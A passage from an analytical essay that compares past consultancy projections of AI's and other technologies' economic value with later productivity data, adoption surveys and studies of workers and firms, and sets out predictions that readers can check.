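| Next-generation genomics | 0.7–1.6 | Reading a genome costs hundreds of dollars, not thousands | Cannot score: the value is mainly longer lives |
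| Energy storage | 0.1–0.6 | About a quarter of new cars are electric | Cannot score: no agreed measure of the benefit |
| 3D printing | 0.2–0.6 | Industry revenue of about $0.015 trillion | Below |
| Advanced materials | 0.2–0.5 | No comparable total | Cannot score |
| Advanced oil and gas recovery | 0.1–0.5 | US crude output up from 7.5 to 13.6 million barrels a day | Probably within |
| Renewable energy | 0.2–0.3 | Wind and solar up from about 3% to 15% of the world's electricity by 2024 | Probably within |

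The ranges in the table sum to $16.7–40.4 trillion, more than the headline figure. The technologies overlap (a phone app may run on a cloud server, for example), so this sum counts some value twice.

Some rows allow a rough check. The extra US oil, 2.2 billion barrels a year, is worth about $145 billion at $65 a barrel. Wind and solar plants produce nearly 4,000 TWh a year more than in 2013, worth about $200 billion at $50 per MWh. Both figures are sales, not net gains, and both are near the bottom of McKinsey's range for each technology. Each factory robot would have to produce about $360,000 of value a year for robots to create even $1.7 trillion, although McKinsey also counted surgical robots and robotic limbs. Every dollar customers spent on 3D printing would have had to create about $13 of value to reach the low end of McKinsey's range.

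The three technologies that probably fell within their projected ranges account for less than a fifth of the projected value. Nearly half of the high-end estimate comes from technologies whose projections nobody can score. It is reasonable to argue that the unpriced benefits of smartphones are enormous, but that argument would support McKinsey's projection equally well at half or twice the size.

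The most relevant row is the automation of knowledge work, because it was a projection about AI. McKinsey expected software to do the work of 110 million to 140 million full-time employees by 2025. Arnon's estimate, which is on the low side, is that AI added 0.01 percentage points to US productivity growth that year. Even a hundred times that would be only 1% of US output, while McKinsey's $5.2 trillion is more than 4% of world output. McKinsey was about right on when machines would be able to do much of this work, but wrong about how soon the economic gains would follow.

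McKinsey's projections were also least accurate where the value depended on machines taking over human work in offices, factories and cars. They were more accurate for oil wells and solar panels, which supply a familiar product to an existing market. The AI projections resemble the first group because most of the gains they forecast come from changing how people work.

### McKinsey's review of its big-data estimates

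McKinsey has twice checked its own estimates, which few publishers do. In 2011 it estimated what companies and governments could gain by analysing large amounts of data in five areas. It said, for example, that US healthcare could save up to $300 billion a year and that retailers could raise their operating margins by up to 60%, according to TDWI's *Great Analytics Requires Difficult Organizational Transformation* (2017).

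Five years later McKinsey estimated how much of that potential each area had captured:

| Area | Share of the 2011 potential captured by 2016 |
|---|---|
| Location-based services | Up to 60% |
| US retail | Up to 40% |
| Manufacturing | Up to 30% |
| US healthcare | Less than 30% |
| EU public sector | 10–20% |

The first three figures come from a summary by the technology news site OODA Loop, and the healthcare figure comes from the McKinsey Global Institute. The EU public sector could have saved about €250 billion a year, according to an extract on The Living Library, a site that collects research on governance. Governments had therefore saved €25–50 billion of that.

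According to Wladawsky-Berger, McKinsey concluded that the potential "has not been overhyped" and that its 2011 analysis had given only a partial view of it. McKinsey may be right, since five years is a short time for hospitals and tax offices to reorganise. But it could have drawn the same conclusion from almost any result. If an area had captured 90% of its potential, the estimate would look accurate, and if it had captured 10%, McKinsey could say that 90% was still available. TDWI asked whether the 2011 benchmarks were reasonable, and measuring how much value was captured doesn't show whether they were.

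The review is more useful as evidence about the speed of adoption. McKinsey found the most progress in location services and US retail, where established firms faced competitors that had started online. Adoption was slowest where no new rival could take the customers, as in government. A projection that applies one rate of progress to every sector would miss this difference.

### Three estimates of the Internet of Things

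The second self-review concerns the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects and machines that collect and send data, such as smart thermostats. In the 2013 report, McKinsey estimated that it would be worth $2.7–6.2 trillion in 2025. Two years later, in *The Internet of Things*, Manyika, Dobbs and colleagues (2015) studied more than 150 uses and raised the 2025 range to $3.9–11.1 trillion. The top figure equalled about 11% of the world economy. Wladawsky-Berger says the range was wide because of the many unknowns at that stage, including costs, regulation and whether workers and consumers would accept the devices.

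Patel, Chui and Collins (2021) checked the 2015 estimate in a report with the same main title, *The Internet of Things*. McKinsey's *The accelerating value of the Internet of Things* put the value in 2020 at $1.6 trillion and projected $5.5–12.6 trillion by 2030. The firm conceded that the market had grown "not as fast as we expected in 2015". McKinsey's *IoT value set to accelerate through 2030* attributes the slower growth to cost, a shortage of skilled people, cybersecurity and the difficulty of changing how organisations work.

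Reaching the 2015 range of $3.9–11.1 trillion from $1.6 trillion in five years would take growth of 20–47% a year. The new range for 2030 implies growth of 13–23% a year. On that path, the value in 2025 would be about $3.0–4.5 trillion, which overlaps the bottom of the 2015 range but is well inside the 2013 range.

The more detailed study did worse. Adding up 150 uses may have given a more precise estimate of what was possible, but each use still needed somebody to buy sensors, connect them and act on the data. McKinsey's estimate for generative AI also adds up separate uses, 63 of them. Patel and colleagues' $1.6 trillion is McKinsey's own estimate, so nobody outside the firm has confirmed even the starting point.

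### Market forecasts with a date

Market researchers usually give a date and a quantity, which makes their forecasts easier to check. In early 2000 the research firm Gartner forecast that businesses worldwide would sell each other $7.3 trillion of goods and services online in 2004. Forrester forecast $2.7 trillion for the United States alone and expected online marketplaces to lead the growth.

Forrester's forecast that electronic sales between US businesses would reach $2.7 trillion in 2004 became a symbol of the dot-com bubble, but it was only about two years early on volume. The US Census Bureau counted about $1.8 trillion of electronic sales by American manufacturers and wholesalers in 2004, and the total passed $2.7 trillion around 2006. That count makes the forecast look more accurate because it includes orders over private networks that companies had used since before the web.

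Forrester was much further off about the marketplaces. According to the McKinsey Global Institute, founders set up more than 1,500 of them in the late 1990s, and most have since disappeared, along with billions of dollars of investment. Companies did start buying online, but mostly through their existing suppliers. An investor who bought shares in the marketplaces because of the forecast could have lost everything even if the forecast total was right.

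In 2015 the research arm of the news site Business Insider forecast about 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, counting any car that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from a driver. By that definition the forecast came true, because carmakers had sold more than 10 million such cars by then. But most readers of the headline would have pictured a car that needs no driver, and in 2020 there were at most a few hundred of those.

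Projections for blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, are harder to check because no one publishes a measure of the value it adds. In 2017 Gartner forecast that it would add $176 billion of business value by 2025 and $3.1 trillion by 2030. The limited evidence available suggests that the forecast was too high. In November 2022 the shipping company Maersk and IBM decided to close TradeLens, their blockchain for tracking cargo, and the Australian stock exchange abandoned its plan to move share settlement to a blockchain. In 2020 PwC projected that blockchain would add $1.76 trillion to world GDP by 2030, the same target year as in its first AI projection.

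In February 2022, Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people, about 2 billion, would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse, a loose term for shared virtual worlds. The gaming platform Roblox, one of the largest such worlds, had around 150 million daily users in late 2025. Even if all of them stayed for an hour, they would be less than 2% of the world's population, so the forecast was too high by roughly a factor of ten. It is too early to check McKinsey's projection of up to $5 trillion of metaverse value by 2030.

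### Projections that were too low

In 2012 the IEA's main scenario projected that global solar capacity would reach about 600 gigawatts in 2035. Capacity passed that level by 2020. The agency raised its solar projections repeatedly over the years, but installations kept exceeding them. It defended the projections much as the consultancies defend theirs, saying that a scenario shows where a given set of policies would lead and doesn't predict the outcome. The IEA assumed that governments would adopt no policies beyond those already announced, and it underestimated how quickly panels would get cheaper as factories made more of them.

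Three directors of McKinsey, a firm that critics accuse of hype, similarly underestimated how far battery prices would fall. In a 2015 book, Richard Dobbs, James Manyika and Jonathan Woetzel predicted that the price of lithium-ion battery packs could fall by a third in ten years, according to Fortune (2015). Figures from the research firm BloombergNEF show that it fell by about three-quarters, and had already dropped by more than a third by 2017.

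Batteries became much cheaper than expected, yet the gain to the economy in 2025 was not obviously above the range McKinsey projected for energy storage. A fall in AI prices likewise would not measure how much the economy had gained.

The best-known low forecast is also the least reliable. In the early 1980s, AT&T reportedly asked McKinsey how many people would use mobile phones by 2000 and was told 900,000. The United States alone had about 109 million subscribers in 2000. Most retellings trace back to a 1999 article in *The Economist*, published nearly two decades after the supposed study. The article gave the figure for the whole world, while many later versions give it for the United States. They cite the magazine or one another, not the study itself. Without the original, nobody can tell whether 900,000 was a central estimate, what handset price it assumed or which market it covered,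 so it shouldn't count as evidence about McKinsey's forecasts in either direction.

### What studies of forecast accuracy have found

A few researchers have scored large sets of forecasts instead of individual cases. Richard Albright (2002) assessed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were very likely to appear by the end of the century. Fewer than half were good forecasts that came true on time, but in computing and communications about 80% were.

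Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) tested how nine features of a technology forecast related to its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Computers and robots were again easier to forecast than other technologies.

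Research on past technology forecasts found that forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early. This is good evidence against the idea that technology forecasts in general lean towards optimism.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged them quite accurate. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other physical equipment.

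These results are less reassuring than they look. Luke Muehlhauser, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed this literature in 2019 and found that many long-range forecasts were too vague to score and few came with a probability. The studies also lack a good way to account for how hard each forecast was to get right. A prediction that computers will be faster in 20 years, for example, would count as correct even though it is obvious.

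Forecasts about AI have a poorer record than those about computing in general. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that most earlier attempts had not been very effective, with chess as an exception. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this worked because chess has a widely accepted rating, whereas most forecasters tried to date the arrival of general machine intelligence, which has no such measure.

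Economic value is closer to the second kind of target. All of these studies mainly scored whether a device or ability would exist, but a projection of trillions of dollars also depends on later steps, such as adoption, prices and what people do with the time they save. McKinsey's 2013 list suggests that projections go wrong at these later steps. The list included fairly cheap gene sequencing and AI that could do office work. Both arrived, but McKinsey overestimated the value of the AI.

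### Official productivity forecasts as a comparison

Productivity is hard to predict even for government forecasters, who have no technology to sell. In 2010, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the forecasts behind the government's budgets, expected growth in output per hour to return to about 2% a year, its rate before the financial crisis. Growth averaged about 0.2% a year in the five years to 2017.

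The OBR repeatedly forecast a recovery in productivity growth that did not come. In November 2017 it cut expected growth by about 0.7 points a year, and in November 2025 it cut its medium-term assumption again, from 1.3% to 1.0%. Errors that run in the same direction for so long count as systematic optimism, though the OBR had no commercial reason to be optimistic. It assumed that productivity growth would return to its historical average, which had been a sensible guide for decades.

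US forecasters underestimated productivity growth in the 1990s. Productivity had grown by about 1.5% a year since 1973, and most expected that to continue. Instead it grew by almost 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, mainly because companies made and used much better computers. Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams (2007) found that economists raised their long-run forecasts only gradually after growth picked up in the 1990s, and had been equally slow to lower them after growth fell in the 1970s. It is hard to tell a lasting change in growth from a few good or bad years while it is happening.

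The pattern repeated after 2004. In the mid-2000s the Congressional Budget Office still expected growth of over 2% a year, but the actual rate until 2019 was about 1.5%. Official forecasters therefore tend to project the recent past, so they miss turns in either direction and would probably miss an AI boom too.

These errors were larger than the gain PwC expects from AI. The OBR was off by almost 2 percentage points a year, and US forecasters by about 1.5 points in the late 1990s, while PwC expects AI to add about 1 point. If productivity growth rises or falls by a point in the next decade, AI could be the cause, but similar swings have happened before without it.

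### Errors of size and errors of timing

A projection can be wrong because the gain never comes or because it comes late. The table compares several of the projections above on this basis. For the Internet of Things, it uses the growth that McKinsey's 2021 figures imply.

| Projection | Target | Outcome | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 2000: US business e-commerce | $2.7 trillion in 2004 | Passed around 2006 | About 2 years too early |
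| Manyika and colleagues, 2015: Internet of Things, low end | $3.9 trillion in 2025 | Implied date 2024–2027 | At most about 2 years too early |
| Manyika and colleagues, 2015: Internet of Things, high end | $11.1 trillion in 2025 | Implied date 2029–2036 | Roughly 4 to 11 years too early |
| IEA, 2012: solar capacity | About 600 gigawatts in 2035 | Passed by 2020 | About 15 years too late |
| Dobbs and co-authors, 2015: battery prices | One-third lower in ten years | Passed by 2017 | About 8 years too late |
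| Gartner, 2022: metaverse | 25% of people in 2026 | Probably under 3% | Size |
| OBR, 2010: UK productivity growth | About 2% a year | 0.2% a year to 2017, and a forecast of 1.0% in 2025 | Size, so far |

The "so far" in the last row applies to other forecasts too. Until a target is reached, a late gain looks the same as one that will never come. In 2002, after the dot-com crash, Forrester's figure would have looked like a simple failure. The metaverse forecast could in principle be met late too, but growing tenfold would take a very different product.

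New technologies often raise productivity only years after companies first buy them, so it is natural to expect AI's gains to arrive late too. With interest rates of 4%, a gain that arrives ten years late is worth about a third less today. The loss is greater for a company that borrowed to build data centres for customers it expected in 2027, because the chips would wear out before those customers arrived.

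Publishers can also excuse a missed projection by saying the gains will come later. After 2020 McKinsey moved its Internet of Things projection to 2030 and slightly raised the top figure, and it could move the date again if 2030 disappoints. A dated range guards against this only if the publisher says in advance what result would show that the estimate was too high. Goldman's forecast for 2034 comes closest to meeting this standard, since it gives a date and an amount. McKinsey's 2023 range for generative AI has no date, so a delay can't count against it.

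## What the economy shows so far

The 2017 and 2018 projections run to 2030, but PwC and McKinsey also described how AI's contribution would grow before then. Nobody can observe the economy that would have existed without AI, so GDP figures alone can't confirm or refute either path. But they limit how large the gain is likely to have been, and readers can check some steps in the calculations directly, such as how many firms now use AI.

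### What PwC and McKinsey expected by now

McKinsey expected AI to add only about 1% to world GDP by 2023, after costs, or 0.2% a year. No economic statistic is precise enough to detect an effect that small. In March 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its official estimate of US productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, a revision as large as the effect McKinsey expected. McKinsey's projection can be tested only after 2023, when the projected yearly gain averages roughly 1.6% of today's output.

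PwC expected productivity gains much sooner. In its main scenario, these gains level off worldwide after about 2025, so they should already be close to the 5.8% of GDP that it projected for 2030. According to *AI offers major productivity boost for global economy*, an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk, productivity would supply about three-quarters of AI's total gain until 2025. Together, these figures imply that AI should have made the world economy 7–8% larger by 2025 (5.8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 7.7). PwC expected the productivity gain in North America to peak around 2025, so it should have reached at least the 6.7% of GDP projected for 2030, or about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year since 2017.

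PwC expected AI adoption to take off in 2021 or 2022, which was nearly right, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But in early 2026 fewer than a fifth of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, which is hard to reconcile with a gain that has already peaked.

PwC's jobs assumption is further off. PwC estimated that 38% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. If the gain peaked in 2025, most of the occupations it expected AI to replace by 2030 should be shrinking fast by now. Frey and Osborne gave cashiers a 97% chance of automation, but the United States still had about 3 million of them in 2024.

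PwC also expected manufacturing and construction to get one of the largest boosts in North America. The Productivity Institute, a British research centre, calculated that output per hour in US manufacturing grew by only 0.3% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025. Something else may have held manufacturing back, but it would have had to cancel out almost all of any large gain from AI.

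PwC therefore projected the gains too early, but its 2030 total could still come true. Its "delayed revolution" scenario reaches $14.2 trillion by 2030, though adoption would now have to grow fastest within the next four years.

### US output per hour

US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau raised this figure to 2.4% on 8 December after an upward revision to GDP, according to Mutikani (2026) in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*.

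Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide because the bureau publishes it at an annual rate, which multiplies any measurement error by about four. The bureau revised growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026), and third-quarter growth from 3.6% to 4.9%.

Longer averages show a moderate pickup in productivity growth, from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.0% a year after that, according to FXStreet's *Stronger productivity trend becoming more evident* (2026). The March revision raised the later figure to 2.2%. Even if AI caused all of the resulting 0.7-point increase, the gain would be slightly smaller than the 0.8 points that PwC's path implies for North American productivity.

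McKinsey's path looks worse on this test. US productivity grew 2.4% in the latest year, 0.9 points above the old average, while McKinsey's path requires an average of 1.6 extra points a year after 2023. McKinsey's figure is for the whole world, and the gains may be smaller in the early years, but the United States is one of the countries that use AI most. The comparison could still be unfair to both firms if productivity growth would otherwise have slowed, though anyone making that argument needs to explain what was slowing it.

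AI probably didn't cause most of the pickup either. Carollo and colleagues conclude that it reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small. The timing supports their conclusion. According to The Productivity Institute, output per hour grew by 2.0% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, but by only 1.3% a year from early 2021 onward. Nearly half of the total increase therefore came in the first 15 months, when lockdowns closed restaurants and shops and left a larger share of work in industries with high output per hour.

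This argument covers only generative AI, while PwC and McKinsey also counted older kinds. But a Census Bureau survey found that fewer than 6% of US firms used any AI in 2017, so older AI is unlikely to explain a change that began two or three years later.

The case for AI looks stronger if productivity growth is measured from ChatGPT's release. Growth since then is considerably faster than 1.3%, though some of it is a rebound from a fall in 2022. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's gains had begun to appear in the data. He pointed to new figures showing that firms had produced as much as previously thought with fewer workers. The bureau's March revision is consistent with this, as it lowered hours worked from mid-2024 onwards and left output unchanged.

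The pattern continued in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% while employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month. Mutikani suggested that rising productivity could explain the weak hiring. Automation would produce fast growth with few new jobs, but so would an investment boom in industries that employ few people, and national totals can't show which is responsible.

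### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

AI investment counts towards GDP as soon as a company builds a data centre, even if nobody ever uses the building productively. A construction boom can therefore raise growth and appear to support projections that are mainly about the gains from using AI.

How much of the spending counts depends on where the equipment comes from. GDP adds up what consumers, companies, governments and foreigners buy, then subtracts imports, because another country produced them. The table shows what happens to $100 spent in four ways:

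| $100 spent on | Added to US spending | Imports subtracted | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers made in Taiwan for a US data centre | $100 | $100 | None |
| US workers building the data centre | $100 | None | $100 |
| An AI subscription bought by a US household | $100 | None | $100 |
| An AI subscription bought by a US bank | None | None | None, unless the bank produces more |

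The bank's subscription adds nothing to GDP by itself because, like stationery, it is a cost of producing banking services. AI companies now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues, but part of that comes from business subscriptions like the bank's. Only extra output from the bank would show that its use of AI has produced an economic gain.

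Estimates of how much AI investment has added to US growth vary widely depending on whether they subtract imports. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in computer equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. His figure includes all computers and software, not only AI, and doesn't subtract imported equipment. Early in 2026, Jan Hatzius said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, since much of the spending raised output in Taiwan and South Korea instead.

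The five largest technology investors planned to increase their capital spending by about $300 billion in 2026, roughly 1% of US GDP. If they spent all of the increase in the United States and imported 60% of what they bought, it would directly add about 0.4 percentage points to growth. If their total spending then stayed the same in 2027, it would add nothing to growth that year, because growth depends on the change in spending. The boost could therefore peak in late 2026 or early 2027, as Hatzius expects, without any fall in investment.

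Data centres also raise average output per hour, even if their customers gain nothing, because they employ few people relative to the value of their equipment. Total factor productivity is a better test because it allows for the extra equipment, but statisticians take longer to measure it and revise it more.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of adoption range from under a fifth of firms to almost nine-tenths:

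| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, early 2026 | Firms of all sizes | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | About 18% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, August 2025 | US workers | Generative AI at work | About 37% |
| National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), February 2026 | Senior executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | About 70% |
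| McKinsey, 2025 | Mostly managers who chose to respond | Regular use in at least one business function | 88% |

By 2025, McKinsey's own surveys had passed the 70% AI adoption it projected for 2030, while the Census Bureau's figure was far lower. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, whether it is a family restaurant or a national bank. Most firms are tiny, so its figure is low even though a much larger share of people work somewhere that uses AI. McKinsey's survey overrepresents large companies and AI enthusiasts, which pushes its figure up.

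How intensively people use AI matters more for productivity than how many use it. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, only about 7% of respondents said their organisation had fully scaled AI, whereas the firm's 2018 simulation projected that about 35% of companies would have fully absorbed it by 2030. Carollo and colleagues found that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all.

The NBER survey is the best evidence here because it covers both use and results. Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and their co-authors surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in samples chosen to represent each country's firms. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but the average was only about 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what an executive got done in those hours, weekly output would rise by less than 4%.

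More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Their executives still expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. That productivity gain is less than 0.5% a year, about a third of what Goldman estimated in 2023 for widespread adoption, and it may come later than the executives expect.

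### What studies of workers and firms have found

Studies of single tasks find large gains more often than studies of whole firms. One of the earliest large studies, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed about 5,200 customer support agents at a software company. The company gave them an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by about 15% on average. New and less skilled agents gained around 30%, while the most experienced gained very little.

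Users can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR repeated the experiment with later tools. Its best estimate was that programmers returning from the first experiment were now 18% faster with AI, though the data were also consistent with no effect. The true gain could also be larger, because some programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and either didn't take part or held back tasks. The original result is therefore out of date as a description of AI, but it is still a reason to distrust studies that ask people how much time they have saved.

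Surveys of that kind still produce moderate totals. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated from their August 2025 survey that generative AI saved American workers about 1.6% of all hours worked. If workers spent all of that time on equally valuable work, productivity would be a little over 1% higher than before ChatGPT. That is around 0.4 or 0.5% a year, too small to stand out from the ordinary fluctuations in the statistics.

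Programming is the clearest example of a large gain on a task leading to a smaller gain in finished products. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described by MIT Sloan in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match the releases, so users may not have wanted much of the additional software.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study, found a larger effect inside a single company. It followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, did double per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. The stable reversal rate is good evidence against a collapse in quality. But pull requests vary in size, and developers with a target to meet can split one change into two.

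The two studies are compatible. Developers can write twice as much code without their company selling twice as much software, because somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and find customers.

In 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, including software development, accounting and teaching. They matched the answers to government records of each person's earnings and hours. Comparing AI users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release, they found essentially no effect on pay or employment in any of the occupations. In the first version of their paper, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

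Workers in the Danish study reported saving about 3% of their time, far less than in the experiments. The experiments used tasks that AI was likely to help with, whereas these workers spent most of their week on other tasks. The study is weaker evidence about output than about earnings, because people can produce more without earning more, especially where unions and employers negotiate pay. It also ended in 2024, before AI agents that could finish long tasks were widely available.

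Goldman's economists have found similar results in company data. In March 2026 they reported no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy as a whole, but a median gain of around 30% where companies had measured the effect on customer support or software development. These findings are also compatible, because software developers and customer service representatives make up about 3% of US workers. A 30% gain for every one of them would raise total output by roughly 1%, and most of them don't yet have gains that large.

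Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that AI has affected jobs for early-career workers and in a few occupations, and they think most of the transition is still to come.

### The J-curve defence

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation now known as the Solow paradox. US productivity growth rose in 1995, about 20 years after the first personal computers. People who expect large gains from AI often argue that it is following the same pattern.

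Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed this into a theory they call the productivity J-curve. A new technology raises productivity only after firms have retrained their workers and reorganised, and statisticians don't count most of that effort as investment. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its processes around AI, so output drops to $9.5 million and measured productivity falls by 5%. The statistics leave out the value of the new processes. Two years later all 100 workers are back in production, and the new processes let them produce $11 million a year. Measured productivity has risen by 16% from its low point, although the true gain is 10%.

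Electricity followed a similar course. Edison opened his first power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories at the end of the century. Many factories had only swapped their steam engine for one big motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had put a motor on each machine and could arrange the machines in the order of production.

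Kristina McElheran and co-authors found direct evidence of a productivity dip from AI itself in Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of US manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI was associated with an initial drop in productivity of about 1.3 percentage points, and older firms lost the most. Firms that adopted AI earlier tended to do better later. But the manufacturers in the study were using AI to run factories, which usually requires new equipment, whereas a company can start using a chatbot in an afternoon.

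Carollo and colleagues also expect a delay. They found small effects so far but think large and lasting ones are likely, because AI has the features of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, leads to other inventions, and keeps improving.

A technology that will never produce economic gains shows none in its early years, just like one that follows a J-curve. Electricity and computers are the usual examples of the J-curve because they succeeded. Using the J-curve to defend AI projections therefore requires evidence beyond the absence of gains so far.

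Reorganising work around AI could be holding productivity down temporarily, but only if firms are doing it now. If McKinsey is right that most companies haven't redesigned their work around AI, reorganisation can't explain weak productivity. These companies might still gain a lot later, but the delay would then be due to slow adoption.

The hidden investment would also have to be large and growing. For it to hide a 1% productivity gain, US firms would have to put about $310 billion a year more into uncounted reorganisation than they did before. For it to hide half a point of productivity growth every year, that extra amount would have to rise by about $155 billion each year. This is possible, since Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that uncounted investment connected with computers and software made US TFP look about 16% lower in 2017 than it was. But such increases couldn't continue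 for long without showing up in firms' payrolls and consultants' revenue.

Firms that reorganised around AI in 2023 should also be more productive by about 2028 than similar firms that didn't. If careful comparisons found no difference by then, the J-curve would be a poor explanation, unless AI takes as long to raise productivity as electricity did. That seems unlikely, since AI runs on computers that firms already own.

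### Predictions that readers can check

Several forecasters have now committed themselves to dates. The last column gives a result that would count against each prediction.

| Prediction | When to check | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hatzius: the boost to US growth from building AI peaks in late 2026 or early 2027 | Late 2027 | AI investment, after imports, adds more to growth in 2027 than in 2026 |
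| Executives in the NBER survey: productivity up 1.4% and employment down 0.7% over three years | Around the end of 2028 | Most firms still report no effect |
| McKinsey: 70% of companies use AI and about 35% use it throughout their operations | 2030 | Representative surveys, weighted by firm size, find much less |
| PwC: AI adds nearly twice as much to GDP in China as in North America | 2030 | Chinese firms that use AI gain no more than American ones |
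| Arnon: AI's addition to US TFP growth peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032 | After 2032 | A clearly larger addition, or one that is still rising |
| Goldman: AI adds 0.1 points to US growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 in 2034 | 2034 | Industries that use AI heavily have grown no faster than before, relative to the rest |

Goldman's forecast of a measurable effect from 2027 is the earliest prediction about the gains from using AI, but GDP figures can't confirm it that year. This is because the predicted addition of 0.1 points is half the size of the correction the Bureau of Labor Statistics made in March 2026 to six years of productivity growth.

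Comparing industries would be more informative. If AI is starting to raise productivity, the gains should appear first in software, customer support and finance, and much later in construction and restaurants. If productivity sped up equally in all of them, that would suggest another cause.

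## The case that the projections are too low

The productivity figures so far are not enough to determine how much AI will add to the economy by 2030 or 2035, because the technology and how people use it are changing quickly. Many people at AI companies, and some economists, expect much larger gains than the consultancies projected.

Optimistic forecasts do not always exceed the consultancies' projections. Bank of America told doubters in May 2026 that they were thinking too small, according to Fortune (2026), but the bank claimed only that AI's boost could eventually be ten times the 0.1% visible now. That is about 1%, roughly what PwC projected in 2017.

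### What the consultancies left out

PwC limited its 2018 study to AI technologies that it expected firms to introduce between 2017 and 2030, so it could not count chatbots that draft contracts or write software. This omission affects the estimated gain from better products more than the estimated productivity gain, because the product estimate relies on uses that people could name in 2017.

The 2023 task estimates, such as Goldman's, are out of date in a similar way. Even economists who doubt that AI will bring very fast growth accept that its abilities have grown enormously since then. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

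None of the consultancies' models accounts for AI speeding up research, which could keep growth higher for much longer than one-off savings can. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were switching to it, with the microscope, which helps scientists make further discoveries.

A 2023 calculation by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, which Cunningham summarises, shows how large the difference could be. If AI makes office and professional workers 30% more productive, and they account for 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%. If AI also speeds up innovation enough to add one percentage point to annual growth, which they assumed rather than measured, output rises another 22% after 20 years.

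More research doesn't guarantee faster growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, notes that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. EIG, a US think tank, points out in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that the number of researchers has already risen enormously. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over research as well as production, yet output is only 4% higher by 2040, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026).

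GDP also leaves out much of what people gain from free or cheap services. Suppose someone uses a free chatbot to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $500. If they spend the $500 on something else, GDP is unchanged, but they have both the will and whatever else they bought. The economist Philip Trammell argues that people should often prefer a future in which GDP grows more slowly to one in which it grows faster. The missing gains are a good reason to think AI is worth more than the projections imply, but not to expect higher GDP.

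### Anthropic's three scenarios

The most detailed published case for much larger gains comes from an AI company. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that sells Claude. Korinek heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Jones is the economist who argues that bottlenecks will slow AI's gains. The paper states that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's.

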